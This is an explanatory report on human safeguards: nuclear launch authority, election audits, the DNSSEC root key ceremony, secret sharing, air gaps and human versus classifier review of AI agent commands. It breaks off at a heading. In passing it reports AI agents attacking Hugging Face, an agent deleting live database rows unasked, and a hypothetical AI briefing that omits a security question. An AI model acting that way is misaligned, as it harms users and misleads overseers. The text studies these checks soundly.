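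Supporters of requiring a second person's consent to a president's nuclear order also argue that the present system depends on officers disobeying at the right moment. Richard Betts and Matthew Waxman, two national security experts, have called it unreliable and constitutionally troubling to depend on military disobedience without clear legal backing. In a survey that Knight-Boyle cites, 61% of Americans were uncomfortable with the president's sole authority to order a nuclear strike.

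Several proposals would add a check on a nuclear first strike:

- A 2025 bill from Senator Ed Markey and Representative Ted Lieu would require Congress to approve it.
- A 2025 bill from Representative Scott Peters would require the secretary of defense to certify to Congress that the order is valid and legal.
- Betts and Waxman would have the secretary of defense certify that the order is valid and the attorney general certify that it is legal, except when the country is under attack.

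Knight-Boyle finds problems with all of them. The second person might be dead, out of contact, or in disagreement with the president, and the United States could then fail to respond to an attack. A veto for an unelected official raises constitutional problems. A secretary of defense whom the president appointed and can dismiss may not be much of a check. Congress and the Pentagon might also disagree about whether an attack was already under way. Knight-Boyle concludes that sole authority may be the best available way to control nuclear weapons, but presents this as a reason to eliminate them.

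The objection about delay is strong when missiles are in the air, but much weaker when the president proposes to strike first and the country is not under attack. Betts and Waxman's proposal accounts for this difference. The constitutional objection is harder to answer, and so is the question of who would be independent enough to refuse. The deputies and cabinet members closest to a president are easy to reach, but they usually owe the president their jobs.

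Greg Weaver, a former Pentagon nuclear planner, worries more about a president who becomes erratic during a war than about one who orders a strike out of nowhere, which he thinks is very unlikely. Requiring a second person's consent would not help much in the wartime case, because more orders could be legal and a colleague would find it harder to object. William Perry, a former defense secretary, and Tom Collina would instead take land-based missiles off high alert to give the president more time. Weaver replies that the missiles' guidance systems might not restart reliably, and that in a crisis both sides would race to put their missiles back on alert.

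### Human control as AI is added

US policy is that a human must decide whether to use nuclear weapons. The Pentagon promised in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review to keep a human "in the loop" for every action critical to informing or carrying out a president's decision. In November 2024, President Biden and China's president, Xi Jinping, affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. That December, Congress declared in the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2025 that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the validation of messages from command authorities and the need for human action to carry out a president's decision. These statements of principle carry no penalties.

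The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the 2027 defense bill, finished in June 2026, contains a stricter rule. It would prohibit using AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The draft does not ban AI from choosing targets for nuclear weapons, but a separate bill from Senator Kirsten Gillibrand would. In late October, the Center for American Progress was still urging Congress to put strong limits on military AI in the final bill, in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*.

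A ban on AI decisions would not settle how much AI may shape the information a human relies on. In 1983 a new Soviet warning system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer in charge, thought a real attack would involve many more and decided it was probably a false alarm, which satellites later confirmed. His reason for doubt didn't come from the faulty system. An officer today might have a harder time finding such a reason if an AI system assessed the same warning and gave a plausible explanation for why there were only five missiles.

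Authentication has similar weak points. Older command systems were largely safe from hackers because they had no internet connection, and Knight-Boyle expects them to become more exposed as the military modernizes them. Launch centers already use software that receives messages over several links, pieces together damaged ones and passes data to the launch controls. Comparing a message with the sealed authenticator is a low-tech check on that software, provided that two people still do it with the card in front of them. If software made the comparison and displayed only the result, both officers would be relying on the same software.

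## How can an election result be checked without trusting the computers?

Scanners count most US ballots, so an official who looks only at the total on a screen is trusting the scanner's software. Because ballots are secret, officials can't phone voters afterwards, as a bank can phone a customer, to ask whether the machine recorded their choices correctly. The evidence needed to check the machine therefore has to exist before the voter leaves the polling place.

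### Software independence

Rivest and Wack (2006), in *On the notion of "software independence" in voting systems*, proposed that voting systems should be software-independent, meaning that an undetected fault in the software can't cause an undetectable change in the result. Rivest (2008), in a revised paper under the same title, adds a test. A system is software-dependent if someone who secretly replaced all of its software could change the winner without fear of detection.

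If a touchscreen machine stores votes only in its memory, officials can't check the result without trusting the machine. The screen can show the voter one name while the machine records another, and a recount only reads the same memory again. If voters mark paper ballots and feed them into a scanner, officials can count the paper by hand to find out whether errors or malicious code in the scanner's software changed the result.

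Rivest recommends verifying the election results rather than the voting system, because he doubts that officials could get the same assurance by examining the software. Nobody can find every error in a large program, and malicious code might recognize a test and behave normally until election day.

It also matters whether officials can correct a wrong result. If they have the paper, they can count it to find the right one. Rivest calls this strong software independence. With weak software independence, they can tell that something went wrong but may have to hold the election again.

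### Keeping the paper safe

A hand count is useful only if the ballots in the box are the ones that voters cast. Procedures vary between US counties, but a typical one works like this:

1. Before voting starts, poll workers show observers that the ballot box is empty.
2. After the polls close, they compare the number of ballots with the number of voters who signed in.
3. Two workers from opposing parties put the ballots in a container, close it with numbered seals, write the numbers in a paper log and sign it.
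4. Two people take the container to the election office, and everyone who receives it signs the log.
5. Whoever opens the container later first checks the seal numbers against the log.

Nuclear units also use seals and two-person teams, but election offices pair people with opposing interests. Poll workers from rival parties usually want different candidates to win, so they have less reason to cheat together, though they can still make the same mistake.

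A seal helps only if someone compares its number with the one in the log. Anyone who can reach both the log and the spare seals could replace the seal and the log, so different people should look after the log and the spares.

*Public Evidence from Secret Ballots* (2017) calls a two-part check *evidence-based elections*. Officials first conduct a compliance audit, which examines whether the paper trail is accurate enough to rely on, and then check the result against it. Without the compliance audit, they could count altered ballots accurately and confirm the wrong winner.

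### What is a risk-limiting audit?

Counting every ballot by hand is slow, and officials can usually get strong evidence from a sample. In a risk-limiting audit, they examine randomly chosen ballots until the evidence for the reported winner is strong enough, and count everything by hand if it never is. The risk limit is the largest chance that the audit will fail to correct a wrong result, so with a limit of 5%, a wrong result has at least a 95% chance of leading to a full hand count. This doesn't mean that a result that passes the audit has a 5% chance of being wrong.

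Officials first need a ballot manifest, a list of the containers and the number of ballots in each. Verified Voting's *Risk-Limiting Audit Methods* (2020) warns that the manifest must not rely on data from the voting system. If hackers removed a box from the list, auditors would never draw a ballot from that box.

The choice of ballots also has to be unpredictable, because someone who knew it in advance could alter the count of the other ballots. Officials therefore often roll dice in public. Georgia's 2026 audit started with randomly chosen state employees rolling 20 ten-sided dice (WSB-TV, *Georgia election 2026*, 2026). A published formula turns the digits into a list of ballots. Anyone can repeat the calculation on their own computer, so the public doesn't have to trust the election office's machine.

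### Drawing ballots at random

The simplest method, ballot polling, needs only the paper ballots and the manifest. Suppose the machines report that candidate A beat candidate B by 51% to 49%. If that is correct, a random sample of 100 ballots should include about 51 for A. But if the election were a tie, A would still get at least 51 about 46% of the time, so a sample of 100 is very weak evidence that A won.

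*BRAVO* (Lindeman, Stark and Yates) gives a rule for deciding when the sample is large enough. The auditors start with a score of 1, multiply it by 1.02 for each ballot marked for A and by 0.98 for each ballot marked for B, and accept the result when the score reaches 20.

If the election was a tie, the two kinds of ballot are equally likely. The average of 1.02 and 0.98 is 1, so the score does not rise on average. A score like that, starting at 1, has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20, which gives the 5% risk limit. If B actually won, the chance is even smaller.

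If A really did win by 51 to 49, the score grows slowly. Its logarithm rises by an average of:

0.51 × ln(1.02) + 0.49 × ln(0.98) ≈ 0.0002 per ballot

A value of 20 corresponds to a logarithm of ln(20), which is about 3, so the auditors need about 3 ÷ 0.0002, or 15,000 ballots on average. The general estimate for a margin m and a risk limit α is 2 ln(1/α)/m², which *DiffSum* (2015) uses as a benchmark for a similar method. Halving the margin quadruples the number of ballots needed because the margin is squared.

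Unlucky draws can require many more ballots. *The ATHENA Class of Risk-Limiting Ballot Polling Audits* (2020) calculates how many ballots auditors would have needed to draw after the 2016 presidential election for a 90% chance of finishing in one round. They would have needed 181 in Alabama, where the margin was almost 29 points, and about 96,600 in Florida, where it was about 1.2 points. The newer ATHENA method would have roughly halved both figures.

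### Comparing each ballot with its machine record

Auditors need to examine far fewer ballots if the voting system keeps a record of how the scanner read each ballot. They first lock the records and check that the votes in them add up to the reported result. Then they draw ballots at random, read them, and compare each one with its record.

This is more efficient because the auditors are looking for errors instead of estimating how many people voted for A, and a wrong result would require many errors. Suppose that A's reported lead is two points but the election was really a tie or a win for B. The errors must then have shifted the lead toward A by at least 2% of all ballots. An error on one ballot can shift the lead by at most two votes, which happens when a vote for B is counted as a vote for A, so at least 1% of the records must be wrong.

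If 1% of the records are wrong, the chance of drawing n ballots without finding an error is 0.99ⁿ, which falls below 5% at n = 299. The formula in *Introduction to Risk-Limiting Election Audits* raises the sample to about 310 ballots because it includes a small allowance so that one serious error doesn't automatically force a full count.

| Reported margin | Ballot polling, on average | Ballot comparison, with no errors |
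|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 600 | 61 |
| 2 points | 15,000 | 310 |
| 1 point | 60,000 | 620 |
| 0.5 points | 240,000 | 1,240 |

These are rounded estimates for a 5% risk limit. The required sample hardly depends on the number of ballots, so a state with 10 million needs about the same sample as a state with one million. A larger fraud is easier to catch. If 5% of the records were wrong, auditors who drew 310 ballots would find no errors only about once in 8 million attempts.

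Finding the ballot that belongs to a record can be hard. Fuller, Harrison and Russell (2026) explain in *Sublinear Risk-Limiting Audits from Direct Ballot Selection and Statistical Ballot Manifests* that scanners at polling places deliberately let ballots fall into a bin in random order, so that nobody can work out how each person voted. Some scanners print a random identifier on each ballot, but auditors may still have to search half a batch for the right one.

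Fuller and colleagues propose reversing the search, so that auditors pick a ballot at random, read its identifier, and look up the record. An attacker could defeat this by printing the same identifier on several ballots. All of them would match one honest record, and other records could then contain invented votes that no auditor would look up. The method therefore also tests for repeated identifiers. For an election the size of Connecticut's with a 1-point margin, auditors would examine 55% fewer ballots than with the best polling methods.

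### What happens when auditors find errors?

An error doesn't invalidate the election, but it may require a larger sample. If the scanner recorded no vote on a ballot that the voter had marked for B, it overstated A's lead by one vote. With a two-point margin, one such error raises the required sample from about 310 ballots to 378. If the scanner counted a vote for B as a vote for A, it overstated the lead by two votes, and the auditors need about 650 ballots. Errors that understate A's lead reduce the required sample slightly.

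The auditors can also cause apparent errors by pulling the wrong ballot from the box, so they need to be careful about retrieving ballots as well as reading them.

If errors keep appearing at a rate that could account for the whole lead, only a full count will be enough. Officials then count all the ballots by hand, and their count replaces the machine result, as *Auditing Elections* explains. If the reported winner really won, the errors only create extra work.

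### Audits since 2020

By common estimates, more than 95% of votes in the 2024 US general election had a paper record. According to MIT Election Lab's *Post-election audits*, all 50 states and Washington, D.C. check results after elections in some way. The Texas secretary of state's office counted 16 states that use risk-limiting audits, according to *Texas launches audit of Senate race results after Democratic sweep* (Radcliffe, 2026).

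Georgia had to examine every ballot in 2020 because Joe Biden's lead over Donald Trump was only 0.3 percentage points. According to the Georgia Secretary of State's *Risk-Limiting Audit Report* (2020), teams in all 159 counties counted about 5 million ballots by hand between November 11 and 19, the largest hand count in US history. The count confirmed that Biden had won. If Georgia had been able to match each ballot to a machine record, it would have needed to check only about 2,100 ballots.

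Georgia now uses batch comparison, in which officials count whole batches by hand and compare their totals with the machine's. They don't have to find individual ballots, but they handle many more of them. Stark (2023) reports that Georgia's 2022 audit covered more than 231,000 ballot cards, and calculates that a newer method would have needed about 1,300.

In 2026, Georgia's legislature required officials to audit many more contests. After the November 3 midterms, officials audited 20 contests, including all 14 congressional races, with a risk limit of 5%. *Georgia's Largest-Ever Risk-Limiting Audit Confirms 2026 Midterm Results With 99.98% Match* (Focal News, 2026) reports that they examined 1,050,204 ballots in 600 batches in less than a week. Some ballots counted toward more than one contest, so they compared about 1.5 million votes. The hand count matched the machines on 99.98% of them,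 leaving about 300 differences, which officials said was within the normal error of a hand count. *Colorado's Post-Election Audit Confirms 2026 Midterm Results, Secretary of State Says* (Focal News, 2026) reports that Colorado's audit found no discrepancies.

Texas launched its first mandatory statewide risk-limiting audit on November 18, 2026. The contests included the Senate race, which James Talarico had won by 12 points. With a lead that large, ballot polling at a 5% risk limit would take only about 420 ballots on average.

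Georgia has also checked its results with software. Enhanced Voting's *Ballot Image Audit Report* (2026) describes a second computer count of scanned images of about 2.1 million ballots from the May primary. There were discrepancies on 16 of the 2,038,067 ballots that voters had filled in on a touchscreen and printed, and on 143 of the 43,833 ballots marked by hand, a rate about 400 times higher. Most of the work is automatic, so officials can check every ballot instead of a sample. But this check isn't software-independent, because the images come from the scanners. If malware altered an image, both counts could agree on the wrong vote.

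A hand audit also takes a lot of preparation. Fuller and colleagues estimate that in large states with moderate margins, 95% to 99% of the total time goes into counting the ballots in each batch for the manifest. They suggest weighing or measuring the stacks to get rough counts, then checking the scanners' more precise totals against these and a sample of hand counts. In their model of California with a 3-point margin, this makes a ballot comparison audit about 438 times faster and a polling audit about 27 times faster. They did not measure these savings in a real audit.

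### How do officials confirm instructions from one another?

Paper ballots protect the count, but an impostor can still disrupt an election by phoning the people who run it. In December 2023 Arizona's secretary of state, Adrian Fontes, and several partner organizations held a two-day exercise to prepare for such calls. Participants came from 14 of the state's 15 counties, and most worked in ten teams of eight to ten people.

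CyberScoop's *Training days* (2024) reports that the session opened with a short video address from Fontes, and that organizers had to prompt the audience repeatedly before people realized AI had generated it. Later, officials got phone calls in which a cloned voice from the secretary of state's office asked for the passwords to their voter registration databases. *How Election Officials Can Identify, Prepare for, and Respond to AI Threats* (Harris, Norden and colleagues, 2024) describes another fake recording, in which a state official ordered polling places to stay open because of a nonexistent court order. All the tools were free or cheap and required no special skills.

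The organizers mostly didn't reveal which material was fake until the end of the second day. By then many participants had started asking callers for credentials and had set up group chats with the secretary of state's office and law enforcement to check what they heard. The exercise shows that people can become more careful in two days, but Harris and colleagues don't say how many participants followed a false instruction, so it doesn't show how many would be fooled in a real election.

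Reuters' *Pastors and secret codes* reports that Colorado's secretary of state, Jena Griswold, told election officials to hang up and call her office if someone who sounds like her calls to change voting hours and they suspect anything out of the ordinary. A good voice clone may not arouse suspicion, so it would be safer to require the callback for every request of a certain kind, such as a change in voting hours or a request for a password.

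Officials can also agree on a code word. The Brennan Center's *How Election Officials Can Mitigate AI Threats to the 2024 Election* (2024) recommends code words, or authentication through a second channel, before sharing sensitive information by phone or online. A code word is quick and works even if the caller is on an unfamiliar phone. Like the personal question that exposed the fake Ferrari call, it fails if the attacker can find the answer in the office's email, so colleagues should agree on it in person. The person receiving a call should ask for the word and never offer it first, because the caller may be an impostor. The office should replace the word after each use, as nuclear forces do with their codes.

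These precautions were not widespread before the 2024 election. In a CNN survey cited by CyberScoop, 33 states described their plans for dealing with fake audio and video, and fewer than half mentioned specific training, policies or programs.

A code word doesn't help when an impostor calls voters rather than officials. In January 2024, a recorded call imitating Biden's voice told thousands of New Hampshire residents not to vote in the primary. State officials issued a public statement in response, which local radio and television stations reported. Reuters found no indication that the call had changed anyone's vote, and the consultant responsible was fined $6 million.

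### What can an audit not establish?

A risk-limiting audit checks whether the machines counted the paper ballots correctly. It can't show that the ballots match what the voters wanted, that nobody tampered with them before the audit, or that everyone who voted was eligible.

A mismatch between the paper and the voter's choices is a particular concern with ballot-marking devices, touchscreens that print a completed ballot. In Georgia the printout has readable text and a QR code, and the scanner counts the code, according to News From The States' *Georgia officials kicked off an audit of this month's election* (2026). Voters can't read the code, so they could approve something other than what they see, as people did at Bybit. Auditors can catch a false code by reading the text, but if the device prints the wrong name in both, only the voter can catch it.

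Rivest counted voting machines that print a voter's choices as software-independent, on the assumption that enough voters would check the printout. According to *Sets of Half-Average Nulls Generate Risk-Limiting Audits*, most voters evidently don't. A voter who does notice an error can ask to start again, but election officials can't tell whether the voter or the machine made the mistake. An audit of these printouts can therefore confirm a wrong result. Hand-marked ballots avoid this problem, although they are harder for scanners to read.

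Radcliffe quotes the former CBS correspondent Lara Logan, who called the Texas audit "worse than useless" because it examined only a fraction of the votes. Logan wanted officials to count every ballot and check voters' citizenship and addresses. Her objection to sampling is weak, since a few hundred random ballots are strong evidence when the lead is 12 points. She is right that the audit couldn't check eligibility, but a full hand count couldn't either, because ballots don't carry voters' names. Officials have to check eligibility through registration records, before a ballot goes into the box.

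Those records can depend on software too. Rivest gives the example of a polling place that signs voters in on an electronic poll book with no paper copy. If someone added 200 ballots to the box and 200 names to the poll book, the totals would still match. A paper record made as each voter signs in would let officials check the poll book.

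## What do air gaps, in-person ceremonies and paper protect against?

Paper ballots let officials catch a faulty scanner because the paper exists before the scanner reads it. Many decisions leave no such record unless people deliberately make one. To do so, they may have to bring the right people, machines and documents into one room and write down everything that happens. One of the best-documented examples of this is the ceremony that protects the internet's domain name system.

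The Domain Name System (DNS) turns names such as example.com into the numerical addresses that computers use. An attacker who forges its answers can send people to a fake bank website. An extension called DNSSEC lets computers detect forgeries by checking digital signatures. Each level of the system authenticates the keys of the level below, starting at the root. A thief with the root's main key could therefore make a forged answer for almost any name look genuine.

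ICANN, the nonprofit that coordinates the system, manages this main key. The company Verisign holds a second key, replaced every three months, that signs the root's everyday records. According to CircleID's *Verisign’s Role in Securing the DNS Through Key Signing Ceremonies* (2023), the main key signs only other keys, so ICANN can leave it switched off for most of the year. It sits inside hardware security modules, tamper-resistant devices that can destroy the key if someone tries to open them. APNIC's *Signing the root in public* (2025) explains that ICANN never connects these devices to a network.

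### Who takes part in the root key ceremony?

ICANN's IANA department runs the ceremony at two secure sites. Under IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Procedure* (2022), a signing needs at least nine people:

- a ceremony administrator, who leads the event
- two internal witnesses, who confirm that everyone followed the procedure
- two safe controllers, each of whom knows the combination of a different safe
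- a system administrator, who fixes technical problems
- three crypto officers, whose smartcards activate the signing device

Each site has seven crypto officers, and a ceremony needs any three of them. They are volunteers from the internet's technical community who don't work for ICANN or Verisign. No contract obliges them to attend, so they can refuse more easily, but the ceremony is also harder to schedule.

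### The ceremony step by step

1. A month or two beforehand, Verisign sends IANA a file of the keys it wants signed for the next quarter. IANA's staff calculate the file's fingerprint and confirm it with Verisign through another channel, such as a phone call or fax. This guards against someone altering the file on the way.
2. On the day, the administrator and a witness enter the safe room together. One controller opens the safe that holds the signing device, and the other opens the safe that holds the smartcards. No single employee can collect both.
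3. Each crypto officer opens a deposit box inside the second safe. The lock needs the officer's own key and a key that the administrator holds. The smartcard inside is in a tamper-evident bag, so damage to the bag would suggest that someone had reached the card since the last ceremony.
4. The staff start a laptop from a DVD that nobody can write to. Malware that reached the laptop's memory during one ceremony can't alter the disc and return at the next.
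5. The three officers use their cards to activate the signing device. A thief who stole the device and two cards still couldn't sign anything.
6. The staff plug in a USB stick with Verisign's file, and the laptop displays the file's fingerprint as 32 words, beginning in one ceremony with "ringbolt sardonic preshrunk dinosaur". A Verisign employee shows identification and proof of employment, then reads out the words for Verisign's own copy. The others compare them with the screen. This catches a file that someone swapped after it reached IANA.
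7. The device signs the keys, and the staff save the signatures on a USB stick for Verisign. Before anyone leaves, the equipment and cards go into new sealed bags and back into the safes, so nobody can walk out with them.

Step 6 uses the full 32-word fingerprint instead of a six-digit code. Reading it aloud would be tedious for every payment but is easy four times a year.

All of these people could still conspire, or the staff could slip in an extra step that the volunteers don't understand. To guard against this, ICANN lets outsiders watch. It prepares a script in advance, and witnesses initial each step and note the time. For the ceremony in California on August 12, 2026, IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 62* (2026) provides the script, the annotated copy, footage from three cameras, the signing logs, and the laptop's operating system with its fingerprint. An outsider could use these to look for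 a signature that wasn't in the script.

Departures from the script are common. One crypto officer, writing for LACNIC, the internet address registry for Latin America and the Caribbean, described the first ceremony in two years with no departures. The staff document each one as an incident.

### A jammed safe and a pandemic

In February 2020 a faulty lock jammed one of the safes at the California site shortly before a ceremony. A locksmith had to drill it open, and the signing took place several days late. The delay did no damage because the new signatures weren't needed until April. If the old ones had expired before the signing, computers that check them would have rejected the root's answers, and many people would have lost access to websites.

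Two months later the pandemic kept the volunteer crypto officers at home. Some sent their deposit box keys to California, where a small group of staff signed enough keys to last nine months instead of three. The officers watched by video.

IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Disaster Recovery and Business Continuity Procedure* (2025) now allows officers who can't travel to send their keys by courier in tamper-evident packaging. If there is no time for that, staff film themselves drilling open the deposit boxes.

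The volunteers provide limited protection because their smartcards are in ICANN's own building, where a large enough group of ICANN staff could physically reach them without the volunteers' consent. The boxes, bags and cameras would make this very hard to hide, but they don't prevent it. ICANN accepts this risk because a root that nobody can sign would also be a disaster.

The delays also affected the main key. ICANN had planned to replace it every three years and did so for the first time in 2018. According to a timeline from NOG.FI, the Finnish network operators' group, the second replacement was planned for 2021. ICANN postponed it because the officers couldn't travel. ICANN generated a new key in 2023, abandoned it because the signing devices were reaching the end of their supported life, and generated another in 2024.

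The new key took over on October 11, 2026. Staff had prepared signatures at the August ceremony for going ahead with the change, postponing it or backing out of it. More than 95% of the DNS servers that report such data had already recognized the new key. According to JPRS's *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), ICANN announced four days after the switch that it had gone as planned, though ICANN was still assessing reports that some systems were affected. ICANN will revoke the old key on January 11, 2027.

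### How threshold schemes work

The rule that any three of seven officers can sign is a threshold scheme, in which any k of n holders can act together and fewer than k can do nothing. ICANN's signing device enforces the rule by requiring three cards, so the rule is only as strong as the device. Secret sharing instead enforces it mathematically by splitting the key so that no holder has all of it.

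The launch-code example with the line y = 7 + 3x had k = 2, because any two points on the line determine where it crosses the vertical axis. The example used ordinary numbers, so a single point can give away some information about the code. An officer who holds the point (1, 10) and knows that the line slopes upward can tell that the code is below 10.

Real schemes avoid this by using remainders. Suppose numbers wrap around at 11, as on a clock whose hours run from 0 to 10. The same line now gives the points (1, 10), (2, 2) and (3, 5), because 13 and 16 leave remainders of 2 and 5. The first two holders can work out the slope as 2 − 10 = −8, which is 3 on this clock. Subtracting the slope from 10 gives the code, 7.

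The holder of (1, 10) alone can't rule out any code. A code of 0 would mean a slope of 10, a code of 1 would mean a slope of 9, and so on. Exactly one slope fits each of the 11 possible codes, so if the designer chose the slope at random, all 11 codes remain equally likely. For k = 3 the designer uses a parabola, which takes three points to determine, and larger values of k need more complicated curves.

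ICANN also splits the key that encrypts its backups among seven other volunteers, who keep their shares in bank deposit boxes or similar places. Recovering the backups takes five of the seven shares. The shares are outside ICANN's buildings, so its staff can't get them simply by drilling open a box.

### The election that nobody could count

Choosing k means choosing between two dangers. If k is high, a few lost keys can lock everyone out. If k is low, a few dishonest holders can misuse the secret. Suppose that each holder has a 5% chance of losing their share and, separately, a 5% chance of being willing to cheat:

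| Rule | Chance that too few shares remain | Chance that enough holders would cheat |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 3 | 1 in 7 | 1 in 8,000 |
| 2 of 3 | 1 in 138 | 1 in 138 |
| 3 of 5 | 1 in 860 | 1 in 860 |
| 3 of 7 | 1 in 170,000 | 1 in 270 |
| 5 of 7 | 1 in 270 | 1 in 170,000 |

The 5% figures are illustrative, and the calculation assumes that holders fail independently. The pandemic was a common-cause failure that kept all the crypto officers away at once.

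In 2025 the International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR), the main professional body for cryptographers, held its election on Helios, a voting system that encrypts votes. Three trustees each held part of the decryption key, and decrypting the result required all three parts. *When your security is too secure* (Gutmann, 2025) reproduces the association's announcement that one trustee had irretrievably lost their part. Nobody could decrypt the result, so the association had to hold the election again.

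The association chose the rule to stop any two trustees from colluding to read people's votes. According to heise online's *WTF*, it treated collusion as a much greater risk than locking itself out. That was probably a mistake, since a group of well-known colleagues is more likely to lose a file than to conspire.

The second vote ran from November 21 to December 20, according to NDTV. Turner, of the technology news site DIGIT, reports that the association switched to a 2-of-3 rule and promised clearer written procedures for trustees. The trustee who had lost the key resigned and was replaced.

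Under the new rule two trustees can collude, which the old rule prevented. A 3-of-5 rule would have kept that protection and also survived two lost keys, but it would have required two more trustees. The association could repeat its election, but an organization that loses the only key to an encrypted file can't recover the file, and one whose secret leaks can't make it secret again. Both should usually add key holders before they lower the threshold k.

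### What does an air gap not stop?

An air gap protects against attacks over a network, and it is stronger than software that blocks connections. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face could still reach an internal service, but a machine with no connection at all would have given them no path out. Someone still has to carry data to and from an isolated machine, though, and that data can contain an attack.

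The best-known case of malware crossing an air gap is Stuxnet, which sabotaged uranium-enrichment centrifuges at Natanz in Iran and was discovered in 2010. The plant's control systems were not connected to the internet, but Stuxnet could spread on USB sticks and in the project files that engineers used to program industrial equipment. It changed the speed of the centrifuges while feeding normal readings to the plant's monitoring systems, so operators saw nothing wrong on their screens.

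Attackers can also get in through suppliers. Security researchers traced the earliest known Stuxnet infections to a handful of outside companies in Iran, some of which worked on industrial control systems. ICANN guards against a swap during delivery by comparing the serial numbers of each new signing device and its sealed bag with details the manufacturer sends separately. This check wouldn't reveal a flaw the manufacturer had built in. Isolated systems also depend on suppliers continuing to support their products, as the abandoned 2023 key shows.

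A genuine file can also be harmful. If an intruder controlled the Verisign computer that prepares the request, the file could contain the intruder's key. The 32 words Verisign's employee read out would still match the file, so the comparison would not reveal the problem. The signing program makes this attack harder by automatically checking for proof that links each request to the previous one. Bybit's cold wallet, though meant to stay offline, had no comparable safeguard.

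An air gap does little to stop an insider who is allowed to cross it. The US military's classified network is separate from the public internet. In 2010 Chelsea Manning, an army intelligence analyst, copied hundreds of thousands of documents from it onto a rewritable CD and gave them to WikiLeaks. ICANN reduces this risk by requiring two authorized people in the ceremony room and the safe room at all times.

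### Paper plans for when the computers fail

Paper protects against changes made after printing. An intruder who edits the online staff directory today can't alter the copy someone put in a drawer last month. The sealed codes in a missile launch center are useful for the same reason. A printout keeps any error that was already in the file, and a printed phone list goes out of date.

In its October 2025 annual review, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre urged organizations to plan how they would keep operating without their computers. It said the plans should be on paper or offline and include a way for staff to communicate without work email. The centre had dealt with 204 nationally significant attacks in the year to August, up from 89 the year before.

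Several companies had to work by hand that year:

- The retailer Marks & Spencer stopped taking online orders for about six weeks after an attack in April. Manual processes in its food business led to extra waste and delivery costs.
- In September, an attack on check-in software from Collins Aerospace forced airlines at Heathrow, Brussels and Berlin airports to check in many passengers by hand.
- Later that month the Japanese brewer Asahi lost its ordering and shipping systems, and its staff processed orders on paper.

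Manual work kept part of each business running, but much more slowly. Some companies can't run even partly by hand. The carmaker Jaguar Land Rover, for example, stopped production for about five weeks after an attack at the end of August.

A paper plan also has to cover verification, because staff who are improvising are easier to deceive. If an intruder has taken over the email and chat systems, even a warning about the attack may come from the attacker. The BBC reported that hackers who broke into the Co-op, another British retailer, in April 2025 sent its head of cybersecurity an extortion message through the company's own chat software. The Co-op told its staff to keep their cameras on in online meetings, check who was present, and not record or transcribe the calls. Cameras are weak protection against a fake meeting like the one that deceived Arup's employee. Printed phone numbers and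 an agreed place to meet would have been safer.

### What can a meeting not fix?

Colleagues who meet in person don't have to worry about cloned voices, and they can see whether anyone looks frightened or confused. But meeting doesn't make their sources of information independent.

Suppose the head of security calls five managers together to consider the request to copy the model weights. Each arrives with the same two-page briefing, which an AI assistant wrote from the chat thread. It describes the new data center as ready and omits the engineer's unanswered question about the security inspection. All five speak honestly, but they approve the copy because the briefing misled them.

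Discussion may not bring out a fact missing from a briefing, even if someone in the meeting knows it. In a 1985 experiment by the psychologists Garold Stasser and William Titus, groups of students chose among candidates for student president. When the researchers divided the information so that each student knew only some of the best candidate's strengths, the groups tended to discuss facts that everyone already had, and they usually chose someone else. An AI-written briefing gives everyone the same facts before the meeting starts, so the discussion may stay on those facts.

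The managers can do better if one of them skips the briefing and gets the inspection report directly from the inspectors. That person should speak first, before the others have settled on a view. The engineer who asked the question should also be in the room. A person should choose whom to invite, because an assistant that left the question out of the briefing might also leave the engineer off the list.

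## How often does a second person catch a bad request?

Any safeguard that uses a second person depends on that person noticing when something is wrong. Researchers have measured how often people notice when approving an AI agent's commands and when checking a colleague's drug doses in a hospital. Neither is quite like deciding whether to copy model weights, but people in both jobs have to stay alert through a long series of routine requests.

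### The swapped command

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, writes software and runs commands on a user's computer. With manual approval, it shows the user a command and waits for permission to run it. In auto mode, a separate AI model called a classifier reads the proposed command and decides whether to block it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment that compared the two.

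Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor and gave them coding work in a test environment. The testers knew that the vendor was evaluating them, but not that it was studying their approvals. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it was harmless because only the displayed text had changed.

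Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused the command. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

| | Classifier blocked the command | Classifier allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

If the testers' mistakes had been independent, it would have taken about 15 testers reviewing each command to match the classifier. Adding one tester to the classifier would have raised the share of commands stopped only from 89.0% to 89.6%, because testers refused just 5% of the commands the classifier allowed, compared with 15% of those it blocked.

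The testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more other prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed the same. This looks like approval fatigue, though Anthropic doesn't say whether the timing of the dangerous command was random. If it wasn't, people who click quickly might have been more likely to see the command late.

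With so many testers, chance could move the 13.6% figure by only about two points either way. The setting is a bigger problem. The testers were not working on their own code and had nothing at stake, so they may have been less careful than usual, although knowing about the evaluation could have made them more careful. Each tester was also approving steps in a task they were running themselves, whereas a head of security reviews someone else's request. Anthropic sells Claude Code and published the result to explain why it was making auto mode the default. The company didn't list the commands, so outsiders can't judge how obvious the danger was.

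### How people treat real prompts

In ordinary use, people reject only 3% of Claude Code's requests for permission to take a single action. That doesn't prove they are careless, since most of these actions are probably safe. But they reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. Plans appear less often and describe what the agent intends to do, so people have more reason to read them. Some people probably reject a plan because they would prefer a different design, so the 39% is better evidence that people pay attention than that they can spot danger.

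Many users avoid the permission prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that let certain commands run without a prompt, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost any command. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks turned off.

Anthropic also had an AI model grade the harm in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. It found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database, in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of auto mode sessions. This is weaker evidence than the experiment, because people who choose auto mode may do different work.

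### When two nurses check a dose

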